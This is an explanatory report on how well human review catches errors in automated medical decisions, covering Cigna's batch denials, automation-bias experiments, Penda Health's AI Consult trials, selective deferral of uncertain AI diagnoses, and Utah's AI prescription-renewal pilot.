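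## Insurance denials and diagnostic trials: how well human review works

Some doctors sign computer-generated decisions without reading them. The best-documented case is Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

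### Cigna's batch denials

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Typically, a nurse screens the claim and then a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, decides. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to just pay for many cheap tests.

Cigna built a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Its software compares every claim with a company list that pairs certain tests and procedures with the diagnoses that justify them. If the diagnosis matches, Cigna pays automatically. If it does not, the software sends the claim to a medical director to deny. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

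At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take doctors 100 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

One of the patients, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, had persistent bone pain. A $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previous record of a deficiency, although doctors use the test to find deficiencies. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so most mistaken denials probably stood.

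Cigna replied that PXDX is simple code-matching without AI and covers only about 50 low-cost procedures. It said it automatically pays 94% of claims that go through PXDX, and that PXDX denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. According to Cigna, the review happens after treatment, so nobody loses care, and doctors in its network should not bill patients for the unpaid amount. A doctor who entered the wrong diagnosis code can resubmit the claim with the right one.

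These points limit the harm, but they do not show that anyone reviewed the denials. Cigna also compares PXDX to Medicare, the federal insurance programme, which rejects some wrongly coded claims without involving a doctor. But if matching codes is enough, the medical director's signature adds only the appearance of medical judgement. Van Terheyden's case suggests that matching codes is not always enough, because his symptoms gave his doctor good reason to order the test.

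PXDX was not AI, but the case is still relevant because the weak point was the doctor's review. A doctor who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds would not catch an AI system's mistakes either.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that California's insurance department was working with other states' regulators to investigate. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to Cigna that the high rate of successful appeals suggested patients were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. This is a reasonable worry, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the rate does not show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

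Cigna's health plans require a medical director to decide what is medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had followed the plans because its directors had approved the denials. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the wording of the plans plainly rules out leaving the decision to an algorithm while a medical director merely "pushes the button". He added that, according to the allegations, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

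At this stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. He also dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. It says in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could then approve the denial if they agreed with it. In August 2026, with two named plaintiffs left, both sides proposed new deadlines in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs would ask by 29 October for permission to represent other patients, and the trial remained set for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

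### Would California's SB 1120 have stopped it?

California responded to concerns about automated denials with SB 1120. Governor Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, and it took effect the following January (Yoo and Harned, *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*). The law bars an insurer's software from acting to "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity (California Legislature, *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, 2024). Only a licensed clinician competent in the relevant area may decide what is medically necessary. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, the patient's medical history.

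Software can still approve claims by itself, as Anthropic's policy for insurers also allows.

The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna could not escape it by arguing that PXDX is not AI. The law also expressly applies to reviews carried out after treatment, so Cigna would have only a weak argument that PXDX refuses payment, not "health care services", because the patient has already had the test.

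California already allowed only a competent clinician to deny a request for care on medical grounds. Cigna used PXDX despite this rule, and argued in court that the directors' approval satisfied it. SB 1120's main improvement is to list what the clinician must consider. If directors never opened the file, as ProPublica's sources said, they could hardly have considered the patient's history, so PXDX as described would be much harder to defend under the new law.

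Even with a clearer rule, the state might not have noticed the problem at Cigna. SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case and does not require insurers to report how long doctors take or how often they disagree with the software. Regulators can inspect the software, survey insurers periodically and impose a penalty for each failure, but to find such a problem they would have to look at how the doctors work. Cigna had evidence of this in the monthly scorecards it sent its medical directors, which showed how many PXDX cases they had cleared. California could ask every insurer for such records, but state insurance law generally does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law overrides it.

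Proper review might also make it uneconomic to deny cheap tests. If it costs a few hundred dollars to refuse a $350 test, an insurer may as well pay for it. Patients like van Terheyden would benefit, but insurers would also pay for more unnecessary tests, and premiums would have to cover them.

### Experiments with planted errors

Cigna's doctors reportedly spent almost no time on each case. Researchers have also tested doctors who do look at the case, by giving them AI suggestions that are deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for rating how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested the categories, but the researchers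 had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists assigned the wrong category to more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Some of them might have misread those 12 mammograms without any suggestion, so automation bias may not explain the whole gap between the columns. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, since it may only lead to an earlier follow-up scan.

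The researchers planted far more errors than a hospital would accept from a real product, and it is unclear which way this affects the result. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion in almost one case in three have more reason to become suspicious than those who see one a month. But the radiologists in the study also knew that their mistakes would not harm patients, so they may have been less careful.

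In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel that can burst. In some of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, while the figure for very experienced readers stayed at 19.

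Experience protected the aneurysm readers completely but the mammography readers only partially. The aneurysm experiment had 30 readings in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. False alarms may also be easier to dismiss than wrong reassurance, because the AI's mark shows an expert exactly where to look.

Language models pose a further problem because they explain their answers in confident prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether training helps. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice and ordinary reference material. A randomly chosen half received advice with deliberate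 errors in three of the six cases. These doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

These doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, knew that AI makes mistakes and were free to ignore it. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not show that training is useless. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent text is more persuasive than a bare category or score, but the trial did not test this. Still, a hospital should not assume that a course on AI will make its doctors reliable reviewers.

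Doctors may also become more confident without looking again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A doctor and an AI system can therefore look like two independent sources when the doctor is largely deferring to the AI.

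### AI alone, doctors alone and both together

Doctors can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases. Half could use the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, hardly better than the 74% of doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

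If this result held in practice, having a doctor make the final decision would lower accuracy. But the researchers wrote the prompt for GPT-4 themselves and gave the model every relevant fact in writing, whereas in a clinic somebody has to find those facts first. Sautmann and Schwartz (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, note that more studies have tested language models on written tests and simulated patients than with real patient information or in realistic clinical settings.

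A later trial was more favourable to combining doctors with AI. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors cases about how to manage a patient's care, where there is often no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so they did not clearly improve on the model's work. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, which probably makes it even harder for a doctor to improve on a written answer.

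### Penda Health: AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, reversed the roles by having clinicians decide and a tool called AI Consult check their work. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree.

AI Consult runs in the background of the electronic record. When a clinician finishes entering the symptoms, tests, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the record to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. Red means a safety concern, which the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing, although they can leave the decision unchanged.

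Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians access to AI Consult, a decision support tool. Doctors who did not know about the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

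The researchers also report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits. One in 18.1 is 5.5%, and if that is a 16% reduction, the original error rate must have been:

5.5% ÷ 0.16 ≈ 34%

The same calculation for treatment gives about 55%. By these doctors' standards, clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. AI Consult had many errors to catch, and it might help much less in a clinic with fewer.

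During the first month, clinicians largely ignored the tool. Penda measured how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. The software also ran silently on the records of clinicians without access, so Penda could compare the two groups, and at first their rates barely differed. Penda had to persuade clinicians to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. It also made the software faster, appointed colleagues as coaches, and showed clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. The rate then fell substantially.

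OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the doctors who rated the records. Those doctors saw only what the clinicians had written, so a tool that prompts fuller notes can make care look better than it is. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

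### The 2026 trial of AI Consult

The next study of AI Consult tested whether it benefits patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They followed the officers' patients for 14 days and asked experts to judge whether treatment had failed.

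Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore does not establish a benefit or rule out a useful one. Treatment rarely fails in this setting because most patients get better anyway. Detecting a modest improvement would take more than 100,000 patients, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service.

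Experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But clinicians did not clearly get better at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs, and those with the tool identified slightly fewer patients as being at risk of diabetes. These results make it more plausible that part of the improvement was in how clinicians wrote their notes rather than in the care they gave.

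The most useful evidence on human review comes from 1,000 red alerts that an expert panel examined. The panel considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

These clinicians rejected too much good advice, which is the opposite of the mammography readers' problem. The panel may have been too harsh, because it judged from records, whereas the clinician could see the patient and may have known that a family could not afford another test. But even if the panel was wrong in half of the cases it criticised, more than a third of the clinicians' choices would still have been unjustified.

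Some alerts helped. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri referred a child to a specialist after a prompt from AI Consult. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the child on medicine. Njeri said that on any other day "that child would have just gone home". The researchers found no serious harm caused by the tool, which cost about four cents per patient.

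### What makes review effective

A reviewer needs enough time to examine the case before the decision is hard to reverse. At Penda, the designers first planned to send alerts when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. But the doctors in Pakistan showed that time alone is not enough.

Reviewers also need information that the AI's answer has not shaped. By Cigna's own account, its directors looked mainly at the codes and policies that the software had used, so they had little chance of noticing what it had missed. A clinician at Penda, by contrast, has met the patient and reached a decision before AI Consult comments on it. A hospital could do the same by asking doctors to enter a dose before they see the dosing tool's suggestion. This would protect their judgement but lose most of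 the time the tool saves, so it makes more sense for dangerous drugs than for routine ones.

Reviewers have to be able to overrule the AI in practice. Cigna's directors could presumably have refused to sign a denial, but opening a file took time, and the company tracked how many cases they cleared. Penda's ranking of clinicians creates a different pressure, because clinicians can improve their left-in-red rate by following every red alert, including the roughly 4% that are unsafe or inappropriate. A ranking based on the share of overrides that experts found unjustified would be fairer, though more expensive to produce.

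Finally, someone has to measure what reviewers do to good outputs as well as to bad ones. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. After review, the share of wrong decisions is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

This is lower than e only if ec is greater than (1 − e)s, meaning that the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil. If the dosing tool proposes 20 harmful doses per 1,000 and doctors catch 15, review reduces the number of harmful doses as long as doctors turn fewer than 15 of the 980 good doses into harmful ones. If a better version proposes only 2 harmful doses per 1,000 and doctors still catch three quarters of them, review helps only if they spoil fewer than about 1 in 670 good doses. The doctors who edited g-AMIE's notes did not meet the condition for review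 to help, because they made more diagnoses worse than they improved.

A hospital cannot tell from the override rate alone whether reviewers meet the condition. Planting errors measures only how many bad outputs doctors catch. To find out how many good outputs they wrongly override, the hospital needs independent experts to judge a sample of the overrides, as the panel in Kenya did.

Good review also takes a lot of time. Spending two minutes on each of 1,000 draft doses takes about 33 hours. If doctors catch 15 harmful doses in that time, each catch takes just over two hours, which is well worth it. With the better version of the tool, each catch would take about 22 hours, and a hospital short of doctors might prevent more harm by using those hours for something else.

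## An experiment in sending only uncertain cases to clinicians

Deferral is a compromise between having clinicians review every case, which leaves them little time for each one, and having them review none, so that no AI errors are caught. The AI handles the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a clinician. Sorting the cases is difficult because it has to be done before anyone knows the right answers.

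Machine learning researchers call this selective classification. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) defines its two main measures. Coverage is the share of cases that the software answers itself, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases, which in the simplest version is its error rate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to keep the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability by having the software decline some cases. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) develops similar guarantees for many kinds of prediction, using cases with known answers that were kept out of training.

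In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (September 2026), Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues applied the idea to AI agents that diagnose patients. Their agent worked through each of 551 simulated emergency cases five times, and the software accepted a diagnosis only if the five answers were very similar. It accepted diagnoses in 272 cases, and three of them were wrong. But running every consultation five times takes about five times as much computing, which is a problem for a hospital that keeps patients' data on its own machines.

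Two months later, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed a cheaper method in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*.

### How the software scores a case

The agent interviews the patient and orders examinations, blood tests and scans. When it is ready to submit a diagnosis, the software hides the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. The software then prompts the same language model to rate whether the collected evidence is enough to support a diagnosis, on a five-level scale from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient".

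The software does not have the model write an answer. It reads the probability that the model assigns to each level, using a tool whose developers describe their work as still in development in the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026). A model may favour one level whatever the evidence, so the software measures this preference with blank inputs and corrects for it. It then calculates a weighted average of the five corrected probabilities:

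score = 0 × p₁ + 0.25 × p₂ + 0.5 × p₃ + 0.75 × p₄ + 1 × p₅

If the model gave the top level a probability of 0.6, the next 0.3 and the middle one 0.1, the score would be 0.875.

Hiding the diagnosis prevents a persuasive but wrong explanation from raising the score. However, the score then measures only whether the evidence could support a diagnosis, not whether it supports the one the agent chose. An agent that orders all the right tests but misreads them can still score highly.

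### Calibration and the three tiers

Before using the system, the hospital fixes three numbers. In the main experiment, these were the share of cases to accept without review (50%), the share of accepted diagnoses that must be right (95%), and the statistical confidence required (95%). The hospital then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the agent on 120 to 300 of its own cases with known diagnoses and ranks them by score. The score of the case halfway down the list becomes the threshold, which the hospital freezes.
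2. It checks how many of the cases above the threshold the agent diagnosed correctly. If the result passes a statistical test, the hospital uses the **single-run tier**. Each new patient has one AI consultation, and the software accepts the diagnosis if the score reaches the threshold.
3. If the single-run tier fails, the hospital tests the **five-run consistency tier**, which ranks cases by how similar five separate diagnoses are. The software uses the diagnosis most typical of the largest group of similar answers. If no two answers are similar enough, a clinician takes the case.
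4. If both tiers fail, the hospital uses the **full-deferral tier**, in which clinicians review every case. It can try again with a better model or a smaller share of accepted cases.

Qiu and colleagues recommend five runs only where staff have already compiled the patient's history and results. A live clinic that fails the single-run test should go straight to full deferral.

The hospital has to choose the 50% share in advance. When the researchers instead searched the calibration cases for the threshold that accepted the most patients, the system met its target on new cases much less often. The search had partly fitted the threshold to chance features of the calibration cases.

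This procedure resembles the local validation a hospital might require before approving a tool as a whole, but it also produces a rule for sorting individual patients.

### The statistical guarantee

Let m be the number of accepted calibration cases and p the share of them that the agent diagnosed correctly. The test uses the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of the true share:

L = (p + z²/(2m) − z × √(p(1 − p)/m + z²/(4m²))) / (1 + z²/m)

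For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. A tier passes if L is at least 95%. A hospital with few calibration cases needs a nearly perfect result to pass. With 300 cases, the software accepts 150, and at most three of those diagnoses can be wrong. With 120 cases, it accepts 60, and a single error lowers L to 92.9%, so the tier fails.

A tier whose true share of correct diagnoses is below 95% has only about a 5% chance of passing. This guarantee assumes that the calibration cases are like a random sample of future patients, that their recorded diagnoses are right, and that nobody changes the model or the threshold afterwards.

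The Wilson bound is also an approximation. With 150 accepted cases, a tier that is right exactly 95% of the time has about a 5.5% chance of passing. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact bound, which would allow only two errors in 150. Testing a second tier after the first has failed gives the system another chance to pass by luck, which could raise the overall risk to about 10%.

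Even when the guarantee holds, it allows one in every 20 unreviewed diagnoses to be wrong. That may be too many for conditions such as appendicitis or a blood clot in the lung, which were both in the experiment. Qiu and colleagues also tried a 98% target on their two sets of emergency cases. With 150 accepted cases, a tier can meet that target only if it makes no errors, and more than 85% of their simulated deployments ended in full deferral.

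### Results on past records

The main agent ran on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qiu and colleagues tested it on 1,605 cases from four sources:

- **MIRA-v2:** 551 emergency cases with seven common conditions, from the Boston hospital where Google tested AMIE
- **CDM:** 599 cases of acute abdominal pain from the same hospital
- **VivaBench:** 274 published case reports from many specialties
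- **Liver cancer:** 181 patients at West China Hospital in Chengdu, each with one of two types of cancer confirmed by pathology

To simulate deployment, the researchers split each set at random into calibration cases and new cases, and repeated this 200 times.

| Cases | Correct, all cases | Correct, top-scoring half (single run) | Simulations ending in full deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA-v2 | 84.0% | 98.9% | 1% |
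| CDM | 81.5% | 96.7% | 0.5% |
| VivaBench | 48.2% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Liver cancer | 92.3% | 98.9% | 72% |

On MIRA-v2, the top-scoring half contained 3 of the agent's 88 wrong diagnoses. Five-run consistency did equally well but took about five times as much computation. Ranking cases by the probability the model assigned to the words of its diagnosis worked much worse, with 89.8% of the top half correct. The researchers also prompted the model to output a probability that the evidence was sufficient. The output was 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, so the hospital would have had to break ties at random to pick out the top half.

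On CDM, the single run usually failed the test, and the system switched to five runs, which got 99.0% of the top half right. In 3.5% of the simulations, a tier passed calibration but missed the 95% target on the new cases. The simulations reused the same patients many times, so they are much weaker evidence than 200 separate trials.

No configuration passed on VivaBench, even with the target lowered to 90% and much stronger models making the diagnoses, so every case went to a clinician. That was the right outcome, but it saved no work.

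The liver result is less impressive than it looks because the agent relied heavily on doctors who had already interpreted the scans. Its overall accuracy was no better than that of a simple program that searched the imaging reports for the names of cancers. When the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions from the reports, accuracy in the top half fell to 94.5%, and without any imaging reports it fell to 84.6%.

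The experiment did not affect any patient's care. All the cases came from past records or published reports, and in the first three sets a language model played the patient. The researchers did not measure how long clinicians would take to review the deferred cases.

The small model also judged whether each diagnosis was right. A larger model agreed with it on 99.5% of MIRA-v2 cases, but both models could make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues' own automated judge agreed with doctors on 92.3% of 181 cases. With a target of 95%, a few misjudged cases could decide whether a tier passes.

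### Trading unreviewed errors against workload

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 100 of them wrong. The software accepts 600 of the diagnoses (60%) without review, and 12 of those (2%) are wrong. Clinicians review the other 400, which include the remaining 88 errors.

If clinicians catch three quarters of the errors they review, they miss 22 of the 88, and 34 errors remain in total. If they reviewed all 1,000 cases equally well, 25 would remain. Selective review therefore leaves nine more errors but requires 600 fewer reviews. The two approaches would leave the same number of errors if clinicians used the extra time to raise the share they catch from 75% to about 85%. It is uncertain whether they would, since the doctors in Pakistan missed planted errors despite having plenty of time.

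A stricter threshold reduces the number of unreviewed errors but adds to the workload. The results for MIRA-v2 imply roughly the following:

| Cases accepted, out of 551 | Unreviewed errors | Cases to review |
|---|---|---|
| About 430 | About 21 | About 120 |
| 328 | 6 | 223 |
| About 275 | 3 | About 275 |

Moving from the first row to the second adds about 100 reviews and leaves about 15 fewer errors unreviewed, or one fewer for every seven added reviews. Moving from the second to the third requires about 17 added reviews per error. The researchers already knew the answers when they found the first two thresholds, so a hospital that fixed its threshold in advance should not expect exactly these results.

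A better score for choosing which cases doctors review can reduce both errors and workload. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a simulation in which software classified patients' past courses of treatment and doctors corrected the results. Choosing cases based on how doctors had judged similar ones reduced the review needed to reach a 5% error rate by 46% compared with choosing at random, and by 28% compared with choosing by the model's stated confidence.

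### When the mix of patients changes

A frozen threshold can become unsafe if the mix of patients changes. Qiu and colleagues tested this by adding patients with the rarer of the two liver cancers they studied, which normally makes up 10% to 15% of primary liver cancers. Once its share reached 20%, the accuracy of accepted diagnoses approached or fell below 95%. In the combined group of 514 patients, more than a third of whom had the rarer cancer, accuracy was 88.3% for accepted diagnoses.

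The test usually responded correctly by sending every case to clinicians. But in each simulation, the calibration cases came from the same mix as the new ones. A hospital that had calibrated its system a year earlier would still be using the old result, and the procedure would not alert it if its mix of cases had changed since then.

The researchers therefore call for continued monitoring of errors among accepted cases, which requires reviewing some of them. If clinicians in the invented example checked a random tenth of the 600 accepted cases, they would expect about one error at the 2% rate and three if the rate had risen to 5%. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the hospital would need to check several times as many cases to detect the change reliably.

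### Subgroups and the gravest cases

The guarantee applies to the average error rate across all accepted cases. In the invented example, suppose 20 of the 600 accepted patients have an emergency. If the agent missed 12 of those emergencies and got everyone else right, its error rate would still be 2%.

In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested software that predicted whether lung cancer patients would die within two years and released without review the patients it classified as low risk. They used the records of 123 patients, 28 of whom had died. Adjusting the software for the lower death rate in this group cut the share of patients who needed review from 100% to 42.5%. Its overall reliability measure stayed at about 91%, but it released 39% of the patients who went on to die.

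Calibrating separately on the patients who died reduced that figure to 1.7%, but only by sending 95.6% of all patients to review. The data included too few deaths to set a useful threshold. This problem will be common because the most serious outcomes are often rare.

Accuracy can also differ between groups of patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that declining uncertain cases can raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups. Zhang and colleagues' agent was less accurate in older patients, who are often at higher risk from a wrong diagnosis. Salem and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each group. On one set of multiple-choice questions, this kept two models within their error limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

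A simpler safeguard is to send certain kinds of cases to a clinician regardless of the software's confidence score. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) recommends this for messages that a model labels urgent or an emergency. Agreement between two models was fairly reliable when they labeled a case as self-care, but not when they labeled it urgent. The rule still fails if both models label an emergency as a minor complaint.

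### Errors made with high confidence

Some wrong diagnoses get high scores. One patient in the CDM set had an inflamed gallbladder, but the agent diagnosed biliary colic, a less serious condition. The evidence was fairly complete, so the case scored 0.853 and the software accepted it. Four more runs all gave the right answer, so the five-run tier could have corrected this mistake.

Repeated runs do not help when the agent makes the same mistake each time. In the liver cases without radiologists' conclusions, several high-scoring patients got the same wrong diagnosis run after run. Zhang and colleagues found similar errors, including a patient whom their agent consistently diagnosed with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, instead of an overactive parathyroid gland. When they increased the runs from five to ten, unreviewed errors fell from three to one, but coverage also fell, from 49.4% to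 46.3%.

### How clinicians handle the deferred cases

Deferral also concentrates errors in the cases clinicians see. On MIRA-v2, about 31% of the diagnoses in the deferred half were wrong, close to the share of wrong suggestions that misled radiologists in the mammography experiment. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest hiding the AI's diagnosis from the reviewing clinician by default and showing only the evidence. This would probably slow each review, as would asking doctors to enter a dose before they see the dosing tool's suggestion.

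A Chinese trial called SCOUT has tested selective review with doctors, using past records of coronary heart disease. Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registration, *Scalable Clinical Oversight of Large Language Models Via Uncertainty Triangulation*, lists a planned enrolment of seven participants, presumably the doctors. In one set of 56 cases, the software would accept the low-uncertainty ones and the participants would review the rest. They would review another 54 cases in full. The researchers presented the trial in August 2026 at the European Society of Cardiology's congress, under a title that begins *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (2026). If the software accepted half of the 56 cases and all 28 diagnoses were right, the true error rate could still be as high as 10%, by the same reasoning as for AMIE's 100 chats.

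## Utah: prescribing pilots that remove doctor review in stages

Utah is trying selective review on real patients. Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, has used software to handle prescription renewals there since January 2026. The software passes some requests to a doctor and recommends renewing the rest. In the first phase, a doctor must approve each renewal before a pharmacy receives it. If the results are good, the state plans to let the software send renewals before doctors check them, and eventually to have doctors check only a sample.

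### The sandbox and the rules it suspends

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the state temporarily suspends some of its rules for a company under agreed conditions. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign each agreement. For prescribing, that is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors. An agreement covers one company and one product for up to 12 months, mainly to gather evidence on whether the state should change its rules.

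Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's software authorise renewals of Utah residents' existing prescriptions. Despite the word "draft", all the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. The licensing division promises not to treat these renewals as unlicensed practice. It also waives some telehealth rules, including a duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

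Under another clause, the division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of renewals that the software authorises, as long as the doctor does not deal directly with the patient or another provider.

All other state law and all federal law continue to apply. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

### What the software can renew, and how

The original list had 192 entries, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives, asthma inhalers and blood thinners. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and a headache medicine containing butalbital, a sedative, which leaves 190. The list leaves out injections and short courses of antibiotics. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not renew controlled drugs, start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

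A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a service that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. It asks the patient what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
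4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

Patients can ask for a human at any point. They must also see a clinician, in person or by video, after a limited number of renewals.

This is a form of deferral, but it relies heavily on what patients know. A patient whose kidney function has declined without symptoms cannot report the decline, and the photograph and pharmacy record will not show it either.

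### The three phases and how Utah counts to 250

The original contract sets out three phases of review:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The contract counts the first 250 patients across all drugs, but the state later changed this. According to the office's FAQ, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, once doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves. The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If the new groups match these classes, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before all the groups can move to phase two.

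The change makes sense because 250 cases spread evenly over nine classes would give each class about 28, far too few to show that the software handles it safely. Under the new rule, good results with allergy tablets can no longer mask a problem with blood thinners. Rarely used medicines may stay in phase one for a long time, but that is better than moving them out of it on almost no evidence.

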